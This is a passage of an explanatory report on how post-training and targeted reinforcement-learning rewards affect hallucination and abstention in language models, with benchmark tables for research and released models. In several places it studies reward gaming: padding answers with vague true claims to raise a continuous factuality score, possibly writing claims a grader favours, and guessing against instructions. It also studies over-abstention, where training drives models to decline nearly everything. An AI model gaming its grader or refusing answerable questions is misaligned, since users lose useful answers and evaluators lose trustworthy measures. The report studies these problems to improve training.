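| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% | 43% |

(With GPT-4.5, OpenAI had reported 55% right and 20% wrong for o1. It notes that results for live models come from their latest versions and may differ from earlier ones.)

OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. The figures support this. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point, o3 scores higher than o1 only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 12/17 of a point, or about 0.7. On SimpleQA the difference was smaller, with o3 giving 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per 100 questions. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less, but said more research was needed to explain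 the difference between o1 and o3.

The developer Willison (2025) thought this one internal test, whose details OpenAI had apparently not published, didn't justify the dozens of headlines about it. The two models may also differ in their pre-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of more reinforcement learning.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Training compared | Measure | Direction |
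|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, then supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | Made-up information, with a supplied text | Much better, then partly worse |
| OpenAI on GPT-4 | Before and after post-training | Calibration on multiple-choice questions | Worse |
| Lin and colleagues | Conventional alignment | False facts stated | Often worse |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Tülu 3 stages | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Better after DPO, slightly worse after RLVR |
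| Kirichenko and colleagues | Reasoning fine-tuning | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Worse |
| Huang and colleagues | Tülu 3 stages | Confident factual errors | Worse at each stage |
| *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* | Qwen3 before and after post-training | Calibration | Better |
| *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* | DPO on instruction-tuned models | Answers with low factuality scores | Worse in five models, better in two |
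| Yao and colleagues | Three recipes for reasoning models | Accuracy | Better with both stages, mostly worse with one |
| OpenAI | o1 and o3 | Wrong answers on PersonQA | Worse, with more right answers too |

Studies disagree mostly because they measure different things. Kirichenko's and Huang's teams tested the same Tülu 3 checkpoints with 8 billion parameters. Kirichenko's team found that DPO raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 10 points, while Huang's team found that it multiplied confident factual errors by 2.4. Both results can be true. A model that has learned to detect false premises can detect one in a question about winged leopards, but a question about an unfamiliar town is worded just like one about a familiar town.

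Studies also differ in whether they count right answers, wrong answers or both. On PersonQA, for example, o3 attempted more questions than o1 and gave more right and more wrong answers. It would therefore look better than o1 in a study that counted only right answers, but worse in one that counted only wrong answers.

Hallucination also depends on what the training data rewards. Supervised fine-tuning cut made-up information in InstructGPT by four fifths on tasks with a supplied text, but it made Tülu 3 worse at noticing missing context, probably because the fine-tuning examples rarely required this skill. Tülu 3's RLVR stage used mathematics and instructions with checkable results, so it provided little training in when to decline to answer.

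## Reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers

Most of the reinforcement learning in the comparisons so far had other aims, such as solving mathematics problems or pleasing human raters. A fairer test of whether post-training can reduce hallucinations is to target them directly, with a reward that is lower for a false answer than for an abstention. Several teams have tried this since 2025, nearly all with GRPO, which scores each of a model's attempts at a prompt against the average for its attempts at that prompt.

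### Eight answers under two rewards

Suppose a model attempts one question eight times. It answers correctly twice, abstains twice and answers wrongly four times. A right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and the developer must choose a score for abstaining. The table shows how far the score for each kind of attempt is from the group's mean.

| Score for abstaining | Group mean | Right answers | Abstentions | Wrong answers |
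|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

GRPO divides these distances by the group's standard deviation (0.87 and 0.83), which leaves their signs unchanged. Under the first reward, training discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally, so the model learns to guess. Under the second, it makes abstentions more likely and wrong answers less likely, while still favoring right answers most.

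More generally, if c of G attempts are right and i are wrong, an abstention that scores 0 is (i − c)/G above the mean. With five right answers, two abstentions and one wrong answer, an abstention is 0.5 below the mean. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions where the model's wrong answers outnumber its right ones, and discourages it where the reverse is true. This is the same 50% threshold as in the net score, but here training estimates the model's confidence from its own attempts, so nobody has to work out beforehand what the model knows.

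### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both rewards in *TruthRL*. (They are not the SimpleQA team, whose lead author is also called Wei.) They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts. Every prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table gives Llama's average results from memory, as shares of all questions, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

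| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scores 0 (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

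Both rewards had the effects that the arithmetic predicts. When abstention scored −1, the model stopped abstaining and gave more right and wrong answers. When abstention scored 0, errors fell by 33 points. Accuracy also fell slightly, so the net reduction in errors came entirely from abstention, not from a gain in knowledge.

The third and fifth rows are the best evidence here for Schulman's argument that reinforcement learning suits this problem better than imitation. Both models abstained on nearly half the questions, but TruthRL had learned much better which ones to decline. The model trained on relabelled examples got 20% right and 34% wrong, while TruthRL got 31% right and 21% wrong.

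When Llama could read retrieved documents, the training cut its errors from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised its right answers from 37.7% to 44.4%. On net, about a fifth of the lost errors became right answers and the rest became abstentions. The training seems to have improved Llama's use of the documents, which is a different skill from recall.

Qwen lost more correct answers as it became more cautious. On questions it had to answer from memory, its errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%, and it declined to answer more than two thirds of the questions.

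The result depends heavily on the grader. Wei and colleagues normally used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to check whether an answer matched the key. When they replaced it with a fixed rule, the trained model got almost nothing right and abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions. Such a rule rejects correct answers with unexpected wording, and scoring those answers −1 rewards the model for abstaining instead.

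### The abstention trap

A fixed reward can make a model abstain too often, even with a good grader. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) traces this to questions where none of the model's eight attempts is right. If the model abstains in two attempts and answers wrongly in the other six, the abstentions score highest in the group, so training reinforces abstaining.

Making the reward for abstention smaller doesn't help with such a group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If an abstention scores d points more than an error, its advantage is

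0.75d / 0.433d = 1.73

The size of d cancels out, so a tiny reward for abstaining has the same effect as a large one. Early in training, most of the groups that affected how often the model abstained contained only errors and abstentions. The model therefore learned to abstain before it learned to find the answers it could have found. In the worst case, with training batches of 64, it soon abstained on everything. All eight attempts then earned the same score, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

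KARL's remedy changes both the reward and the order of training. The reward depends on whether any attempt in the group is right. If at least one is, abstentions and errors both score −1. If none is, an abstention scores +1 and an error −1. Training then has two stages:

1. Half of the questions use this reward. The other half use an ordinary one that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a group with no right answers has no effect. The model improves its recall without losing the habit of abstaining.
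2. All questions use the new reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, and got these results on held-out questions from the same dataset.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed reward for abstaining, as in TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
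| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL cut errors by 38.6 points, of which 4.0 became right answers and 34.6 became abstentions. The right-or-wrong reward removed fewer errors but replaced them all with right answers, raising accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 4.0 for KARL. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that were not in the training data, the fixed reward cut right answers from 55.8% to 39.0%, while KARL raised them slightly, to 57.7%.

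Whether KARL is better than the fixed reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one. In the eight-answer example, KARL would treat the two abstentions as failures because two other attempts were right. It encourages a model to answer even if only one attempt in eight succeeds, a much lower threshold than 50%. On Natural Questions, KARL gave 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions than the fixed reward. It is therefore better unless a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the break-even ratio was only 0.75. KARL scored higher on the paper's own reliability measure in both cases.

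Training can also cause the opposite failure, where the model rarely or never abstains. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't reverse this because there were no abstentions to reward. Training on questions that the model already got right about 90% of the time had almost the same result. The model abstained on 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong, because few of its training questions were ones it needed to decline.

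Small models seem especially sensitive to the exact reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the score for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions, with right answers scored +1 and wrong ones −1.

| Score for abstaining | Granite 3.3 2B, abstained | Granite, right | Qwen3 4B, abstained | Qwen3, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
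| −0.25 | 7% | 46% | 7% | 60% |
| 0 | 78% | 15% | 16% | 56% |
| +0.3 | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48% |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise. In *TruthRL*, changing the score from −0.5 to +0.5 raised Llama 3.1 8B's abstentions only from 15% to 34%, although that model had documents to read. A developer can't assume that a reward that works on one model will work on another.

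### All-or-nothing rewards for factual answers

These rewards require questions with short answers that can be checked against a known correct answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a reward that also works on ordinary requests, which have no single right answer. A language model compares the whole response with web pages on the subject and gives it 1 point if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. A long response with one contradicted detail therefore gets the same score as a response with ten.

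"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also scores 1. In the eight-answer example, right answers and abstentions would both score 0.5 above the mean, so this reward doesn't favor answering correctly over abstaining. A KL penalty stops the model from declining everything by penalising it for moving too far from the original model, which already answers many questions correctly. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative responses.

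They compared the reward with several alternatives on Qwen3 8B, including VeriScore, a continuous score that splits a response into claims and measures the share that the evidence supports. AlpacaEval, in the table, uses a language model to judge the overall quality of the responses.

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval score | Average of ten ability tests |
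|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, continuous score | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing score | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward removed the most errors without lowering the average on the ability tests, which include mathematics, code and following instructions, except on the smaller Qwen3 4B, where the average fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The continuous score did more damage because a model can raise its share of supported claims by adding true statements that are vague or irrelevant. An all-or-nothing score gives no partial credit for adding them.

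Almost none of the errors that training removed became right answers. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of questions and abstentions rose to 55%, while right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to give its best guess every time, its accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% compared with 20.2%), so it had neither gained nor lost knowledge. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6), because the model had learned to leave out most of the claims it would have got wrong.

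### Long answers with more facts

A reader may want a biography with more true statements, not only fewer false ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for this. If an answer contains T claims, of which the evidence supports F, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW

The first term rewards precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail. In the third term, W is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep the answer relevant. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

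The third term proved essential. In an early experiment without it, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The table shows how each combination affected Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six sets of questions that call for long answers.

| Reward | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Precision | Preferred to the original model |
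|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, with heavy weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

The model in the third row scores best on the factual measures, but a judge preferred its answers only slightly more than a third of the time. Chen and colleagues chose the fourth row, which leaves out the detail term, as their main model. On average, its answers had 11.3 fewer unsupported claims and 5.5 more supported ones than before. Of the methods here for answering from memory, this one comes closest to replacing errors with facts rather than just saying less.

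Some of the extra facts may come from reasoning before answering, which can help a model recall what it has stored. The original Llama answered at once, and the researchers first taught it to reason. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, without reinforcement learning, raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5, so reinforcement learning clearly contributed to the extra facts. However, a version of VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final measure, and no people checked the answers. The model may partly have learned to write claims that VeriScore is more likely to count as supported.

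The result also complicates the finding that continuous scores damage quality. The comparison in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* appears to have used VeriScore without a preference term. Chen and colleagues saw the same damage when they rewarded precision alone. A continuous score may work well enough if another part of the reward discourages padding.

### Rewarding honest confidence

All of these methods settle during training how sure a model should be before it answers. A doctor and a quiz player want different thresholds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, left that choice to the user by having the model always answer and state its confidence q, from 0 to 1. In their method, RLCR, the reward is

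R = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer

R = −q² for a wrong answer

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². A model therefore does best by reporting its true confidence. Since p² rises with p, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A reward that covered only the match between confidence and correctness would lack this second property, because a model could earn a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence.

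Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with up to ten paragraphs of text that sometimes lacked the necessary evidence. Ordinary right-or-wrong training reached 63.0% accuracy with an expected calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR reached 62.1% with an error of 0.03. On six other question sets, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA, ordinary training worsened the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, and RLCR reduced it to 0.21.

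RLCR doesn't reduce errors by itself, and the model still answered 38% of HotpotQA questions wrong, about as many as with ordinary training. It helps when a user or program discards answers with low confidence, but only as well as the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On the six other datasets, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful for choosing a threshold, but a strict one would discard many right answers and still let some wrong ones through.

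### Whether caution carries over to new questions

LeCun's objection about raters is weaker if caution carries over to new subjects, and the evidence that it does is fairly encouraging. TruthRL's model was trained on CRAG and also abstained sensibly on three other sets of questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose slightly. KARL's caution carried over from general questions to biomedical ones.

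Caution can also spread to tasks where it lowers accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems, Gao and colleagues found that the fixed reward made Llama abstain 28% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL kept accuracy at 62.5%.

A more serious limit is that models trained this way may abstain only when instructed to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) told a model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in half of its training prompts. When they tested it without that instruction, it didn't decline any unanswerable questions. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt. *TruthRL* and the short-question tests in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also used prompts that allowed models to abstain, so the low error rates may not hold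 for users who ask a question without adding such an instruction.

### What more training adds

Wang and colleagues show most clearly how hallucination changes during training. They trained MiMo 7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, and Qwen3 4B for 140 steps, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for an error. On TriviaQA, MiMo's hallucination rate fell steeply in the first 40 steps and then levelled off, while its accuracy hardly changed at first and began to rise only afterwards. The model learned when to abstain faster than it learned to answer correctly.

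The final results for the two models differ sharply between familiar and obscure questions.

| Model | Test | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo 7B | TriviaQA | 36.5% → 45.9% | 61.5% → 27.9% |
| MiMo 7B | SimpleQA | 1.9% → 2.2% | 51.1% → 14.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | TriviaQA | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | SimpleQA | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% |

Right answers replaced about 30% of the eliminated errors on TriviaQA, whose training questions the researchers used, and almost none on SimpleQA. This fits the earlier evidence on recall, which suggested that small models had never stored many of SimpleQA's answers.

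Two other ways of using more compute helped only up to a point. With KARL, making eight attempts per question instead of four raised accuracy from 32.2% to 42.7%, because four attempts often missed an answer the model could find. Sixteen attempts were no better than eight. In *TruthRL*, repeated rounds of DPO lowered the average error rate with documents to 31.7% by the third round, but a fourth round raised it to 42.8%.

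Wei and colleagues also trained models of different sizes. The table gives their results on CRAG with documents. The shares of right answers are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% → 48.9% | 45.1% → 21.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 45.1% → 38.1% | 45.4% → 16.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% |
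| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 56.2% → 58.2% | 27.1% → 18.2% |

Before training, the largest model made far fewer errors than the others. After training, all five gave wrong answers to between 16% and 22% of questions, and the largest differed mainly in answering more questions correctly. This supports OpenAI's claim that a small model can avoid errors by abstaining from questions it can't answer. Size didn't make the models better at abstaining. When the trained models didn't give a correct answer, Qwen 2.5 3B gave a wrong one instead of abstaining 26% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 32B did so 44% of the time.

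These experiments provide little evidence about scaling. Most of the models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest, a Llama model in *TruthRL*, had 70 billion. The training runs were also short. Chen and colleagues used about 4,000 prompts once each, Jha and colleagues trained for at most 500 steps, and the clearest curve covers 140 steps. The experiments can't show where gains would level off for a frontier developer, which can train for far longer on far more varied questions.

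However, there is reason to expect the early plateau at any scale. Even a perfectly calibrated model will keep making some errors if it answers whenever its confidence is above 50%. Once it has learned that policy, more steps under the same reward do not encourage more caution. To reduce errors further, the developer has to raise the penalty and lose some right answers, or improve the model's recall or its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

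## What released models show about size and post-training

Released models are mostly much larger than those in the reinforcement learning experiments, and developers train them for much longer, so they can show whether the same pattern holds at frontier scale. If it does, larger models should know more, but how often they guess should depend mostly on how developers trained them.

### A test that separates knowing from guessing

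The AA-Omniscience benchmark suits this question because it measures accuracy and guessing separately. Jackson and colleagues, at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, assembled 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

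Models answer from memory, without documents or tools. They are instructed that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, so guessing goes against the instructions. The grader is also fairly lenient about hedging. For example, it counts a response as an abstention if the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment and then names two philosophers who might have. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions may favor OpenAI's models, and that most of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

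### Size and guessing in 2025

The first results, from November 2025, support part of the case for scaling pre-training. Among open models, whose sizes are public, larger ones generally answered more questions correctly. Grok 4, which tied with GPT-5 for the highest accuracy of any model tested, has 3 trillion parameters, according to Elon Musk, whose company xAI built it.

But larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed on only 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Two of Nvidia's models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, also beat models of similar or greater size. General ability didn't reliably predict net scores either. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' index of reasoning, coding and other skills, but had poor net scores because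 they guessed often.

The table compares four of the 2025 models. Jackson and colleagues published the accuracy and hallucination rates, and the other columns follow from those. "Neither" includes partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Right, as share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% |
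| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 44% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small and inexpensive model, gave fewer than half as many right answers as GPT-5 but also fewer than half as many wrong ones, so its net score was higher. A user who values a right answer at one point is better off with Haiku if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.8 points.

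However, Haiku's answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's. Both models were wrong more than half the time when they answered. Haiku's caution roughly made up for its lack of knowledge, so its low hallucination rate alone makes it look better than it is. Claude 4.1 Opus gave the most reliable answers of the four because it combined fairly good knowledge with some caution.

### A year later

Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as a result. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at maximum effort. The difference, 12%, is the share of questions it answered wrong. It did not answer 21% of questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%.

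Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the best net score in November 2025 was only 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. The change of questions can't explain the improvement, because it made the test harder. Models also don't seem to have memorised the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. When it launched the new version in October, 86 models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

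Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus because it answers far more questions correctly. When it fails to find the right answer, it seems to guess at least as often as Opus did. GPT-4.5 showed the same pattern, and here too we can't tell from the scores alone whether the gains come from newly stored facts or better recall.

Google's newest models are much more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have hallucination rates of about 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. LFM3-1.7B, a Liquid AI model with only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. It probably knows few of the answers, but it gives a wrong answer to only 8% of the questions it doesn't get right, so it is wrong on at most about 8% of all questions. Fable 5.2 is wrong on 12% of all questions. OpenAI's argument that even a small model can avoid errors by recognising its limits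 therefore holds on a difficult public test.

The two Gemini models answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, either because they decline some they could get right or because they could not get them right anyway. Fable 5.2, at three effort settings, has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. The Gemini models therefore score no higher than 64, which at a 4% hallucination rate means an accuracy of at most about 66%. Per 100 questions, they give at least 13 fewer correct answers than Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, but also at least 8 fewer wrong ones. Because Fable has the higher net score, the Gemini models are the better choice only for someone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one.

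GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate is closer to Fable 5.2's, at 59% with maximum effort, Artificial Analysis reported in its November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. Leading developers' models differ more than tenfold in how often they guess, and differences in size or knowledge can't easily explain this. Pre-training does little to train a model to abstain, so post-training is the most likely cause. If so, Google has either chosen a different balance between answers and errors than Anthropic and OpenAI have, or found a better way to train models to recognise what they don't know.

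### What more thinking changes

Comparing one model at different effort settings rules out differences in training. The last two columns are calculated from Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score.

| Effort | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 57% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 59% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

More thinking produced slightly more correct answers, as expected from the research on recall, but had no clear effect on guessing. The published scores are whole numbers, so the true guessing rate at maximum effort could be anywhere from 51% to 63%, and rounding alone could explain the differences between the three settings.

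Gemini 4 Carbon may have guessed more when it did more thinking. Its rate on the current leaderboard is 4% at medium effort, but in October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported 11% at high effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. If both results come from the same version of the test, switching from medium to high effort could nearly triple the rate. Comparisons between companies' models can easily be misleading if they don't specify each model's effort setting.

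### GPT-5 with and without search

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5 are more favorable than those from AA-Omniscience. Two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show results for GPT-5 and earlier models on benchmarks that call for long answers. LongFact asks about concepts and objects, and FActScore asks for biographies. Both are normally scored by splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each one. The table leaves out LongFact's concept questions, on which most of the models made few errors.

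| Model | LongFact objects, no search | FActScore, no search | LongFact objects, with search | FActScore, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 3.1% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 7.9% | 24.2% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 9.6% | 37.7% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 1.3% | 6.9% | not shown | not shown |
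| GPT-4o | 1.1% | 5.6% | not shown | not shown |

Without search, gpt-5-thinking's error rate on biographies was less than a sixth of o3's. But GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, also did far better than o3. Some of the improvement from o3 to GPT-5 may have come from fixing a problem specific to OpenAI's early reasoning models. gpt-5-main, the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended thinking, did slightly worse than GPT-4o on both tests.

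The mini version matched gpt-5-thinking on biographies, and even nano, the smallest of the three, had a far lower error rate than o3. Like the TruthRL results, this suggests that a small model can keep its error rate low. But the charts don't show how many correct facts each model included, and a small model could get the same error rate by writing shorter or vaguer biographies.

GPT-5's hallucination rates of 81% on AA-Omniscience and 3.7% on FActScore differ partly because only the FActScore rate is a share of all the claims the model made. The tasks also differ. A model writing a biography can leave out an uncertain date, but a model asked for the date has to give one or abstain. Good results on long answers therefore don't show that a model will abstain on hard questions.

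Search cut the gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3 on biographies from about 20 percentage points to less than 5. It may also have narrowed the gaps between the four models in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which gives results for real user requests, because all four could search.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
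|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps show whether a model improved by saying less. If the percentages apply to an average response, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.3 incorrect claims per response and o3 made about 1.1. Incorrect claims therefore fell by roughly 70% while correct claims fell by only 6%, so most of the improvement did not come from saying less. The change from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main involved a larger loss of correct claims. Incorrect claims fell by about 0.4 per response, but correct claims fell by 0.9.

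### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's more recent system cards use a different test. The company collects ChatGPT conversations in which users reported factual errors by earlier models, removes identifying details and has new models respond. It then measures how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's larger models tended to do better than its smaller ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. At those settings, Astra had less time to recover facts or check its answer by thinking, so more of the improvement there probably comes from what it learned in training.

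These conversations give new models an advantage. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of conversations, but not the same ones. If a tester collects conversations in which users caught the older model making a mistake, the older model will look much worse, although the two are equally reliable. OpenAI says the set over-represents difficult cases and warns against treating the error rates as typical, but that warning doesn't remove the bias in comparisons between models. The size of the bias depends on which models' errors users reported, and OpenAI identifies them only as "prior models".

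The system cards don't specify how many conversations the test included or how OpenAI identified errors. Without those details, outsiders can't repeat the test or judge how certain a small difference is. The Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy raised the same kind of problem about Astra's evaluations in general, and Willison raised it about PersonQA.

OpenAI's announcements can be harder still to interpret. The Verge (2026) reported the company's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged. A fall of about half could be from 20 false claims per 100 responses to 10, or from 2 to 1. The new model also gives more concise answers, according to heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*, so it may have made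 fewer false claims partly because it made fewer claims overall. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* leaves similar uncertainty. It promises a "significant step up on factuality" from a model that costs half as much to use as GPT-5.6 Terra. If the new model is also smaller, the improvement would be good evidence for better training, but price is only a rough guide to size.

Two other tests are more informative about honesty. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ordinary use, OpenAI had it write new final replies to a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations. Sol concealed uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5. The system card also implies that Sol fabricated facts more often, though OpenAI says the overall rate was very low and the model that judged this category was less precise. For Astra, OpenAI set tasks that would normally need a search, then disabled the search tool.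 At maximum effort, Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra. This improvement is valuable even if Astra remembers no more facts than Sol, because users have little reason to check an answer they believe a model has looked up.

### Concepts that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026) isolated guessing in *PHANTOMBENCH* by asking models about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real terms and names to invent 62,411 concepts, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models what each concept meant, when it originated, where it was found and whether it existed.

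Any response that treats an invented concept as real counts as a hallucination. No model can raise its score by knowing more facts, so the two definitions of hallucination rate give the same result. Jung and Gonen also tested models on real but rare concepts and found that models that declined to discuss the invented concepts generally declined to discuss the rare ones too (a correlation of 0.78). The test therefore also provides some evidence about long-tail facts. However, web searches found about 4.6% of the supposedly invented concepts in a sample.

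Six popular open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated at very different rates on the full set. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3% of its responses and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. Because the models are similar in size, such a large gap must come mostly from training. Newer models don't always hallucinate less, since Gemma 2 9B, from the previous generation of Google's open models, did far better than Gemma 3 12B.

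The next table averages the results over the four kinds of question, using smaller samples of the invented concepts.

| Model | Hallucination rate, invented terms | Hallucination rate, invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 13% |
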